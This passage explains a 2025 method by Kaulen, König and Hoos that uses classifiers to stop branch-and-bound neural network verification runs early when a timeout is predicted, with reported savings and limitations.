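A verifier can also stop a search before the time limit if the search is unlikely to finish. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained classifiers that predict every 10 seconds whether a run will time out. The classifiers use the margin at the original input, the first lower bound, the number of unstable neurons and the progress of the search, such as the share of branches already proved. If the predicted chance of a timeout exceeds 99%, the run ends with "unknown".

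The fuller results in König's thesis cover three verifiers and eleven benchmarks with a 600-second limit. On average, the method correctly flagged 85% of timeouts, wrongly flagged 5% of the solvable queries that ran past the first check, and cut running time by 64%. For α,β-CROWN, total running time fell from 326 to 72 hours, while the number of solved queries fell only from 5,785 to 5,767. The saving was this large because nearly nine-tenths of the original time had gone to queries that α,β-CROWN never solved.

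The method works less well where there are few examples to learn from. On one benchmark with a single unsolved query, early stopping lost 10 of 979 solved queries and cut running time by only 20%. The savings also exclude the time needed to collect training data, which requires running many queries up to the full limit. Kaulen and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on queries from the same benchmark. A new budget would change the bounds, the number of unstable neurons and the share of queries that time out, so the classifiers might need new training data for each ε.
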